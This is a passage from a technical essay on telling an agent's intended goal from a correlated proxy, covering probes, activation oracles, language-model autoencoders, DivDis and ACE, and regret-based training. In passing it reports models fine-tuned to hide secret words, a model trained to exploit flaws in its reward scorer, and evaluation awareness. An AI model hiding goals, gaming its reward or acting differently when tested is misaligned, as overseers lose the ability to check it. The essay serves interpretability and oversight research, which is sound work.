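where c and w are the labels for coin and wall, again +1 or −1, and s (between 0 and 1) measures how far the activation has drifted towards the wall. In training c = w, so u = c whatever s is, and the borrowed probe gets every training state right. For a coin without a wall, u = 1 − 2s. The probe detects this coin if s is below one half and misses it if s is above.

A bad score on the training states would therefore show that the direction had changed, but the direction could also change without lowering the score. If an agent learned about coins elsewhere and then trained on CoinRun, its coin activation could well begin to respond to the wall too, since this wouldn't reduce its reward.

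An agent trained only on CoinRun has no other tasks to borrow labels from. The researcher could train a second agent on levels with coins in random places and find its coin direction, but she couldn't use that direction directly in the first agent. The two agents' hidden units needn't correspond, since reordering a network's units along with their weights doesn't change its behaviour. She could show both agents the same states and fit a linear map between their activations. But if those states come from ordinary levels, where the coin and wall always appear together, they only determine where the map sends the two combined. The map could still send the second agent's coin direction to the first agent's wall direction.

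The missing labels are easier to get for a pretrained language model, because its training text includes coins in pockets and fountains, and levels that end in doors. If someone then fine-tunes the model on a narrow task where target and proxy coincide, those other settings can still be used to fit a probe.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how well probes carry over from one context to another. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

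Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes only on Alice's examples, where the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give. The labels therefore don't determine which of the two a probe should detect, as the researchers themselves point out. In Bob's examples, the two answers differ.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were fitted on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one fitted with correct labels in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap, while ordinary logistic regression recovered 68% and CCS 54%.

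Results varied widely around these averages. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews and 40% for science questions. When the researchers mixed ten or more phrasings of the prompts for one model, the figure for CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while ordinary logistic regression did slightly better. Fitting CCS on everyone's examples, including Bob's, provides off-diagonal data without labels, but it reduced the average for CCS to 15%, perhaps because Bob's answers flip between the two texts of a contrast pair just as true answers do.

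In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training context. Applying this rule takes no off-diagonal data, but the reason to trust it is that they had seen how the probes behaved with Bob. Those results are an example of a track record that could justify a prior.

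It is less clear that this record applies to coins and walls. The rule probably succeeds because the model works out the truth before it settles on an answer, so some layers represent the truth but not yet the answer. A coin and a wall are both visible in the input image, so there may be no layer that represents one without the other. The quirky models were also trained on Bob's examples, so they had to separate the truth from the required answer. Only their probes were limited to diagonal data, whereas in CoinRun the agent's own training data are diagonal too.

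Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect the change of context without labels. They recorded the probes' outputs at all layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual later outputs were by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method could flag when a model meets cases where the goal and the proxy no longer coincide, but it wouldn't show which one the probe tracks in those cases.

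*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that a probe can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong. It trains a second persona inside the model, rather than a probe, to report on the model's knowledge.

### Decoders that answer in words

A probe answers only the question that the researcher chose when labelling the data. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a language model, the decoder, to answer any question about another model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a commercial language model first writes prompts that give this target model some attribute, such as a persona, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. The decoder then receives the target model's activations on each prompt and learns to give those answers.

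Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA questions, they used seven labelled datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?". In a third task, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) before or after the ones whose activations it received. To feed in an activation v, they put a placeholder in the decoder's prompt and changed the decoder's own activation h at that point to

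h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

which gives the added vector the same length as h.

They then tested these "activation oracles" on the secret-keeping models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One group played a guessing game, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed a secret instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that uses no activations, which writes the beginning of a confession and lets the model finish it.

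An oracle that names one secret word in five is useful to an investigator who can check its suggestions. But Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think training on the LatentQA data makes such guessing more likely, because many answers in the data are hard to recover from the activations. They had a language model split other models' reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that might be answerable from the activations for the first. With this and other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

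Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only when at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer. Agreement helps when errors are random, but if a decoder systematically mistakes the end of the level for the coin, all ten samples could agree on the wrong answer.

### Where do these labels come from?

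The proof about identical labels assumed that the fitting procedure doesn't use the meaning of the word "coin". A decoder made from a language model does use it, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Naming a feature in the prompt had little effect on a linear probe, but an oracle is trained to respond to the question. However, the language model learned what "coin" means from pretraining text in which coins and level ends often occur apart, so the decoder still relies on decorrelated data.

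Besides the word's meaning, the decoder has to learn which activations go with the word. If the decoder is a copy of the model under study, the two probably share many directions, and what it learned about one prompt can carry over to another. The CoinRun agent isn't a language model, so someone would have to train a decoder to interpret its activations, using descriptions of training states. "The character has reached the coin" and "the character has reached the end of the level" would describe the same activations. The decoder could distinguish the meanings of the two sentences, but it would have no way to tell which part of the activations belongs to which.

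Even when both models are language models, training one to read the other's activations can work poorly. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained one decoder from Llama 3 and another from Ministral, both on Llama 3's activations. On six kinds of factual question, the Llama 3 decoder was right 41% to 84% of the time and the Ministral decoder 0% to 20%.

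Using the decoder to answer questions about goals requires a further assumption, that being told to do something and being trained to do it look alike in the activations. In the LatentQA data, the correct answer is known because a prompt told the model what to do, but an agent that learned to seek coins through reward received no such instruction. The secret-word results suggest that the assumption sometimes holds, since those models had learned their secret through training.

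### Shuffled biographies

Li and colleagues ran what amounts to an off-diagonal test of decoders. They invented people with a favourite food, a country of origin and so on, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on their biographies. In the first version of the biographies, the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. The decoder received activations from the fine-tuned model but had not been trained on the biographies.

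| Fact about the person | Decoder's accuracy, facts fit the name | Decoder's accuracy, facts shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 72% | 3% |
| Favourite food | 19% | 3% |
| Favourite drink | 1% | 0% |
| Favourite music | 33% | 6% |
| Favourite sport | 29% | 8% |
| Favourite board game | 42% | 1% |

With the shuffled model's activations, the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the facts the model had learned. The decoder seems to have recovered the name and guessed the rest from its own knowledge. In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught the decoder about invented people the target model knew nothing about. The decoder should have scored zero, but it gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question.

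Better training helps somewhat. On Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled biographies, their oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. So the oracles extract some information from the activations, although the open models themselves could answer over 80% of these questions.

This kind of error would be a particular problem for a goal probe because it would favour the intended goal, which is the answer the designers hope for. A language model that recognises a platform game with a coin in it will probably guess that the player wants the coin, because people write about games that way.

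*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes another test that separates the text from the model's understanding of it. The researchers gave a model logic and arithmetic problems, some complete and some with a necessary fact missing. They inserted the same neutral words into the model's reasoning on both versions, then gave an oracle the activations on those words and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. The activations on those words may not have contained the difference, so the test doesn't prove that the oracle overlooked it. But the oracle's answers hardly changed between versions, so they couldn't be evidence about the model's state.

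### Rebuilding the activations from the description

Checking a description against the activations themselves might avoid the need for human labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second turns z back into an estimate ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description is good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. The method still uses some labels, because both copies are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation.

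The descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations and became more useful in several tests during training. But they also made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout. A description can identify an activation without being a good account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same activations better.

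On diagonal data, for example, the activation at the end of a CoinRun level contains d₁ + d₂, the coin's contribution plus the wall's. Whether the first copy always writes "coin" or always writes "end of the level", the second can learn to turn that text into d₁ + d₂, so the reconstruction error is zero in both cases.

The method has still found a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. The training documents included an invented study of those flaws. Investigating agents that could read the descriptions, but not these documents, worked out the goal, and some descriptions even named the study. However, the copy that wrote the descriptions had started from the same fine-tuned model, so its weights already held some information about the study. Li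 and colleagues' results make it hard to know how much of the descriptions came from that information.

### How would one check a described goal?

Suppose a decoder outputs that the CoinRun agent "wants to reach the coin". A simple first check is to run the decoder again without the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues did this for models that lie about politically sensitive topics, the answers were as good as before or better. An unchanged answer is not evidence about the agent, while a changed one shows that the decoder uses the activations, though these could encode the wall rather than the coin.

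*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks each claim separately, using stories and marketplace scenes made by filling the slots of a template. The researchers therefore know exactly what each activation can contain and which slots the model hasn't read yet. A decoder that fills in an unread slot must be guessing. The same check could expose guesses about a game, but by the end of a CoinRun level the agent has seen both the coin and the wall, so it wouldn't flag a claim about either one.

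Another possibility is to change the situation and see whether the description changes as it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, which has no observable correct answer. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. In every case the descriptions mentioned being tested no more often than before, and usually less often, though some of the differences were within the noise. In the example they print, the rewriting also turns a multiple-choice question into a chatty message, so format changed along with realism, and the usual evaluation-awareness probe had turned out to follow format.

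They also edited the descriptions. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a reward for even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the test worked only because following the request and earning the reward required different answers. In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent running to the right looks the same whether its description contains "coin" or "end of the level", and editing one into the other might not change its behavior.

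The remaining evidence is the decoder's record on other models, whose goals researchers had planted and therefore knew. Those models must be much like the one in question. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested decoders made for four ordinary models, unchanged, on copies of those models that had learned to hide a word. The decoders named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

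Those decoders had learned from models without the secret. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues instead trained oracles on small models that already had a quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. These oracles rarely reported that quirk, either in the same model family or when given only the difference between two models' activations, though they could still detect a different quirk. Oracles trained on a normal model detected both. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is present in all its training examples but never mentioned in the training answers. They tested only models that showed the quirk at full strength.

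They conclude that oracles are most reliable for behaviour introduced by an identifiable fine-tuning step, because there is then an earlier version of the model without it. If an agent learned to run to the end of the level from its first successful games, such a version may never have existed.

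## What data can separate target from proxy, and how little is enough?

Most of the methods that separated a target from its proxy used cases in which the two differ, such as Bob's wrong answers or the biographies with shuffled facts. Data can help in this way only if they include a case for which the two hypotheses predict different things, and if something other than the probe establishes which prediction is right.

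One such case can change the odds a lot. In Bayesian terms, an ordinary training state leaves the odds between the coin and level-end hypotheses unchanged, because both predict the same label. Suppose one label in twenty is wrong. A state with the coin in the agent's section and the wall elsewhere then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, if its label agrees with the coin hypothesis. Prior odds of three to one for the coin would still be three to one after a million ordinary training states, but this one state would raise them to 57 to one.

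The second condition rules out the probe's own output as evidence. A researcher can run her coin probe on thousands of states with a moved coin, but she can only tell whether the probe follows the coin by comparing its answers with labels from another source.

### Which data meet both conditions?

Levels where the coin has been moved away from the end can separate the target from the proxy. When the agent passes a coin halfway along, "coin here" is true and "level end here" is false, and the game's records supply both labels. One level yields many such states, but they share a background and a coin position, so they are less informative than the same number of states from different levels. Labeled data from other tasks or from language can also be used, as long as coins and level ends vary separately in it.

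An edited image can also separate the target from the proxy, without a new level. The researcher could paint the coin out of a frame from the end of a level or paste one into an earlier frame, and she knows the right label because she made the edit. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) trains classifiers on such pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels. The training objective pushes the gradient of the classifier's output to line up with the difference between the two examples.

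For a linear probe, that gradient is the weight vector. In the layer from the earlier example, the two activations are a·c for the coin and b·w for the wall. Painting out the coin at the end of a level changes them from (a, b) to (−a, b). Only the coin's activation changes, so a weight vector aligned with that difference gives the wall zero weight. A crude edit could spoil this, because the CoinRun network that the 2020 team studied behaved unpredictably on images unlike those in the game. Having the game draw the same frame without the coin would be safer.

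Some ordinary training frames can also separate "coin visible" from "wall visible", but they don't separate the two goals. The coin can scroll into view slightly before the wall does, and after a high jump it might drop below the bottom of the frame while the tall wall stays visible. The game's records show which object is in view. But if the coin lies directly beside the wall, each level has only a few such frames, and a coin that has just scrolled into view is always at the right-hand edge of the picture. A probe could fit those frames by detecting something new at that edge. An agent with either goal would also keep running right in all these frames, because the coin still marks the end of the level.

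Failed episodes from early in the agent's training don't help separate the target from the proxy. In the failures Langosco and colleagues describe, the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. If it dies in an early section, both labels are 0 throughout the episode. If it dies in the last section just before taking the coin, both are 1 there. Failures make the training data more varied, but the two labels still match in every state.

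Anyone who has the network's weights can also compute its output for an input it has never received. This doesn't require playing the game, but someone still has to supply an input for which the hypotheses differ, such as a picture of a coin without a wall. The output can then be used to answer a question about the network itself. For example, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage of a level. But the output can't be used as labels for a coin probe, which have to come from whoever chose or drew the pictures.

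If a researcher creates off-diagonal cases by editing activations instead of using pictures, a probe fitted to them learns whatever division she assumed between the coin's contribution and the wall's. She could record the activations at the end of a level, subtract the wall's contribution, and label the result "coin, no wall". But diagonal data give her only the sum of the two contributions, d₁ + d₂, so she has to guess how to divide it. If she subtracts the wrong vector, she will still write the same label, because the label is her own description of the edit and nothing checks it.

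### One labelled exception

How many off-diagonal cases does a probe need? In the layer with activations a·c and b·w, a probe with weights p and q gives the score p·a·c + q·b·w. The training states require

p·a + q·b = 1

which many pairs of weights satisfy. Now add one state with a coin and no wall, labelled +1 because the coin is there. Its activations are (a, −b), so it requires

p·a − q·b = 1

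Adding the two equations gives p = 1/a, and subtracting them gives q = 0. One labelled case therefore turns the ambiguous probe into a perfect coin detector, however large b is. If the researcher were labelling level ends instead, the same state would be labelled −1, giving p = 0 and q = 1/b.

This relies on fitting every label exactly, and a penalty on large weights discourages that. Suppose a = 1 and b = 3, as before, and the researcher uses ridge regression without an intercept, with λ = 10 and 1,000 training states. The table shows how the fitted probe scores a coin without a wall, for which the correct score is +1.

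| Labelled states with a coin and no wall | Probe's score for such a state |
|---|---|
| None | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.32 |
| 3 | +0.14 |
| 10 | +0.61 |
| 1, counted 100 times | +0.95 |

With only one exception in the training data, the probe still follows the wall. The coin detector, with weights (1, 0), has a penalty of 10. The original weights, 0.1 and 0.3, have a penalty of only 1, and getting the single exception wrong adds (1 + 0.8)², or 3.24. The fitting procedure therefore leaves most of the error on the exception uncorrected. Scores on ordinary training states stay above 0.99 in every row, so a held-out test on ordinary levels would not reveal the difference. An easy remedy, shown in the last row, is to give the exceptions more weight than ordinary states.

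Noise can also make a single labelled exception misleading. Suppose the coin activation in that frame is −1 instead of +1, even though the coin is there. The frame's activations are then (−1, −3), exactly like those of an ordinary state with neither object in it. Its label contradicts the labels of hundreds of such states, so giving it more weight makes the probe worse. Several independent exceptions protect against this, because the activation is unlikely to be wrong in all of them.

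A probe that reads many activations also needs more labelled cases. Without noise, each case imposes one equation on the weights. Two equations are enough for two weights, but a probe on a real layer may have a thousand. Suppose a third activation is 6 in the one labelled frame, because of some oddity in its background, and 0 in all the training states. The smallest weights that fit everything exactly are about 0.18 for the coin, 0.27 for the wall and 0.27 for the oddity. This probe gets the labelled frame right mainly because of the oddity, so it wrongly scores a moved coin against any other background at −0.64. To prevent this, the researcher needs moved coins in many different places and against many different backgrounds, so that the coin is the only thing they have in common.

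### What unlabelled levels can add

Cases where the target and proxy differ can help even before they are labelled, because candidate probes disagree on them and the researcher can use those disagreements to choose which states to label. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) also depends on such cases. It trains a shape-based and a texture-based image classifier to correct each other on unlabelled pictures, and it assumes that the unwanted correlation fails in those pictures, because otherwise they would contain no evidence against the correlation.

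DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, builds the disagreeing classifiers deliberately. It trains one network with several output heads, f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which is a complete classifier. It needs labelled data in which target and proxy coincide, and unlabelled data in which they sometimes don't. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

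The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. The third compares how often a head gives each answer with the expected frequencies, which stops a head from answering "yes" to every unlabelled case.

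Suppose the four cells of the grid are equally common in the unlabelled data. Two heads that both follow the wall always agree, and their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If one follows the coin and the other the wall, they agree half the time, and one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Their mutual information is then zero, so training pushes the heads toward this pair. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than constant disagreement because a head and its exact opposite always disagree but rely on the same feature.

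To choose a head, DivDis then ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Labelling random cases also works but wastes some labels on cases where the heads agree.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which waterbirds appeared only over water and landbirds only over land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better of the two networks raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came from making the heads differ. On this dataset and one other, DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a car or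 truck, one well-chosen label was enough to pick the right head. DivDis was over 75% accurate on these pictures, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

DivDis does less well in other settings. One test used a dataset of celebrity faces where the unwanted correlation was only partial. When the researchers could tune each method on the worst group, DivDis had 55.0% accuracy on that group, compared with 81.1% for the best rival. In a toy problem, its 20 linear heads spread out over the whole range of lines that fitted the data, including mixtures of the two features. A list of candidates may therefore contain many that don't match any concept a person would recognise.

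A goal probe would apply the method in a more restricted way. Lee and colleagues train the network together with its heads, so training a head can cause the network to develop the feature that head relies on. With a probe the network stays fixed, so the heads can only detect a coin feature that already exists.

### How often the candidates disagree

DivDis looks better in the example with four equally common cells than it would on less balanced data. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled states are off the diagonal. A perfect coin head and a perfect wall head then agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.37 nats. A worse pair of heads will have a lower training loss if their answers are closer to independent. This would matter in CoinRun, because if someone moves the coin in a level with ten sections, the two labels differ in only two of them, the one with the coin and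 the last one.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this share the mix rate. DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which pushes classifiers to disagree as much as possible, works best at 100%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) also finds that the best choice of learning algorithm depends on the unlabelled data. It reports that the second-best choice can lower accuracy by up to 20 points, and that training more candidates doesn't make up for the loss.

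Daniels and colleagues propose a loss that needs only a lower limit on the mix rate. With two heads and a limit of 10%, it selects the 5% of unlabelled cases for which "first head no, second head yes" is most probable and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same with the answers reversed and ignores all other cases. In tests on six image and text datasets with perfectly correlated features, this loss beat the two earlier methods at a mix rate of 10%. With the limit set to 50%, it also did best at rates of 50% and above, but did poorly at lower rates. Raising the limit until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse gives an estimate of the rate without labels, although the researchers used the true answers to help choose their cut-off.

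One of their experiments replaced the human label with background knowledge. The task was to tell whether a diamond was really in a vault or someone had tampered with the sensors that reported it. In the labelled data the sensors were always right, while in the unlabelled data about 10% of the positive reports were false. Nobody in this setting tampers with the sensors when the diamond is safe, so when the two heads disagree, the head that answers "no diamond" must be tracking the diamond, and nobody has to check a vault. The method's AUROC came within one percentage point of the best existing detector's. Coin and wall lack this asymmetry, because moving the coin produces both a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin.

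### Fifty levels and one choice

*CoinRun*, a 2023 paper by researchers at the company Aligned AI and several other institutions, applied this approach to the CoinRun game. It replicated the moved-coin result and then tried to correct it with a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation").

ACE first learned from the ordinary training levels which situations earned a reward. Each example consisted of the last two frames, to show the character's speed, with a bar at the top that encoded the action. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It moved mostly to the right, saved the first 50 time steps of each level and received no information about rewards. ACE used these data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

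A person then looked at two pictures, each scoring highly under a different candidate, and chose the one that showed the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps with the chosen candidate as its reward, in levels where the coin had been moved. A "prudent" version skipped this choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels.

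| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The person's choice is a single bit of information. It meets the second condition because the two candidates disagree about those pictures and the person knows which one shows the goal. But the experiment as a whole needed more than one bit. Somebody had to know that the coin was the thing to move and build 50 levels in which it had moved. Without the off-diagonal cases these levels supplied, the person would have had nothing to choose between.

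The improvement is also partial. The script misses the coin in 44.5% of levels, and the best agent reaches it in a little over a third of those. But *CoinRun* gives examples of different behaviour, such as an agent that turns back from the right-hand wall to fetch the coin, so at least some of the gain comes from pursuing the coin.

The method's own contribution is hard to judge because the 2023 paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't describe how it finds the candidates. Two years later, Daniels and colleagues published a loss from the same family of methods, which they describe as "patent pending". They tested it on image and text classifiers, and the company partly funded the work. An independent group could now try the published loss on CoinRun. Daniels and colleagues warn that two heads may learn to disagree about some unrelated feature, so the candidates might not include the coin.

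### Exceptions for the agent

So far the exceptions have mostly been used to train the probe, which leaves the agent unchanged. A researcher who wants to know what an existing agent pursues can record its activations in levels with a moved coin. But if she trains the agent on those levels, it may acquire a different goal, and her probe's results may no longer apply. ACE used its levels first to find the candidate rewards and then to retrain the agent.

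Adding exceptions to the training data can work very well if the aim is only to train an agent that seeks coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, their agents went past the moved coin far less often. A larger share of such levels helped more. Clips on the web page *coinrun videos* show an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. It went for the coin wherever it lay, even though it had never met one near the start in training.

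Small displacements helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide. One possible reason is that when the cheese is near the corner, an agent loses only a few steps by going there first and then looking around.

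*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few training levels that separate the true goal from the proxy may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels separate the two. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average by ignoring the true goal in those levels. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average reward, it may produce this agent. The paper proves that such an agent exists whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, but whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

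The researchers measured the threshold in three grid worlds, varying the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% exceptions when they were supposed to reach cheese but could go to the corner instead, and when they were supposed to open chests but could collect keys. When the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results suggest that the threshold depends heavily on the task and the proxy.

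One can lower the threshold by choosing training levels according to regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret in exactly the levels where the coin has moved, so a training procedure that selects for high regret will find and repeat those levels. In the ideal version, an adversary picks the levels where each policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum regret. The paper proves that a policy within ε of this optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mixture of those levels it meets.

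Real methods only approximate this. One keeps a store of high-regret levels and replays them, and another also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the cheese-and-corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were exceptions, while ordinary training failed at that share. With exact regret values, the editing method succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With a practical estimate of regret, based on the best return the agent had achieved in a level, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. High returns there were so hard to reach by chance that the estimate missed them.

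If target and proxy coincide in every training level, a method that only replays levels cannot find one that separates them. The editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create such levels. The proofs also assume that the reward in those levels is reliable. For both the agent and the probe, someone must be able to produce a case where target and proxy differ, and there must be evidence of which is right in that case.

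### When another proxy remains

Data that separates one pair of possible goals can leave another pair indistinguishable. Moving the coin separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, but reaching the end wall and running as far right as possible still lead to the same behaviour. Separating those two required a permeable wall.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* revisits the maze in which agents that had learned to reach a yellow line then chose a yellow gem over a red line, apparently because they preferred colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simplified version of the maze with pure colours and no dead ends, which cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

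Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, which is the familiar result. But when the line was green instead, many agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither line was yellow.

They favour an explanation based on how the agents receive colour. An image consists of three tables of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. During training, an agent could find the yellow line equally well through the red numbers, the green numbers or both. An agent that relies on red can see the gem but not a green line, so it goes for the gem. An agent that relies on green can see both objects and may prefer the line.

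To check this, they trained 100 agents on a plain black background and gave each one a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test explained 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape after all.

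The agents all went through the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the choice of levels. In another group of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who had fitted probes to a few of the other agents would have had no reason to expect this preference.

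The choice between a red line and a yellow gem separates colour from shape, and the researchers could observe directly which one each agent chose. But this test didn't show that "colour" stood for at least two different features, because red and green had coincided in every yellow line. Someone had to think of new cases to separate red from green.

If the researcher can list all the candidates, the number of labels she needs grows slowly with the number of candidates. Labeling a case where half the remaining candidates give "yes" and half give "no" eliminates half of them, so three reliable labels are enough for eight candidates. Those labels can't eliminate an unlisted candidate that gives the right answer in all three cases. In CoinRun, moving the coin doesn't change how it looks, so a probe fitted to levels with moved coins might respond to anything yellow and curved, as the 2020 agent's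 critic once seemed to do when a shape in the background came into view.

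## Does a probe that separates the two show which one the agent pursues?

Suppose the researcher uses levels with moved coins to fit two clean probes. One detects the coin wherever it lies, and the other detects the end of the level. She knows that the network represents both, since she can read them from its activations. She doesn't yet know which one the agent pursues, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses this information.

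Two agents could have identical weights up to some layer, where one activation encodes the position of the coin and another the position of the end wall. After that layer, A's actor steers toward the coin and B's steers toward the wall. Any picture produces the same activations at this layer in both agents, so a probe there gives the same output for both. But when the coin is moved, A fetches it and B runs past it. The published CoinRun agent resembled B in that it had a coin feature but still ran past the coin.

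A probe closer to the output could detect the agent's next move, but in an ordinary level both goals require the same move.

The researcher could watch the agent where the coin and the end of the level lie in different directions. She could also change the coin's represented position inside the network, and the agent would then have to go towards the new position. Other changes in behaviour wouldn't be enough, since blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws changed its behaviour a good deal and nobody would say that it had been pursuing buzzsaws.

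### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region in the upper right corner, so the cheese and the corner didn't coincide perfectly, unlike the coin and the end of the level.

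Mini and colleagues first watched the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They kept 5,239 runs through mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting the cheese would have been right that often. A regression that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was near, and straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

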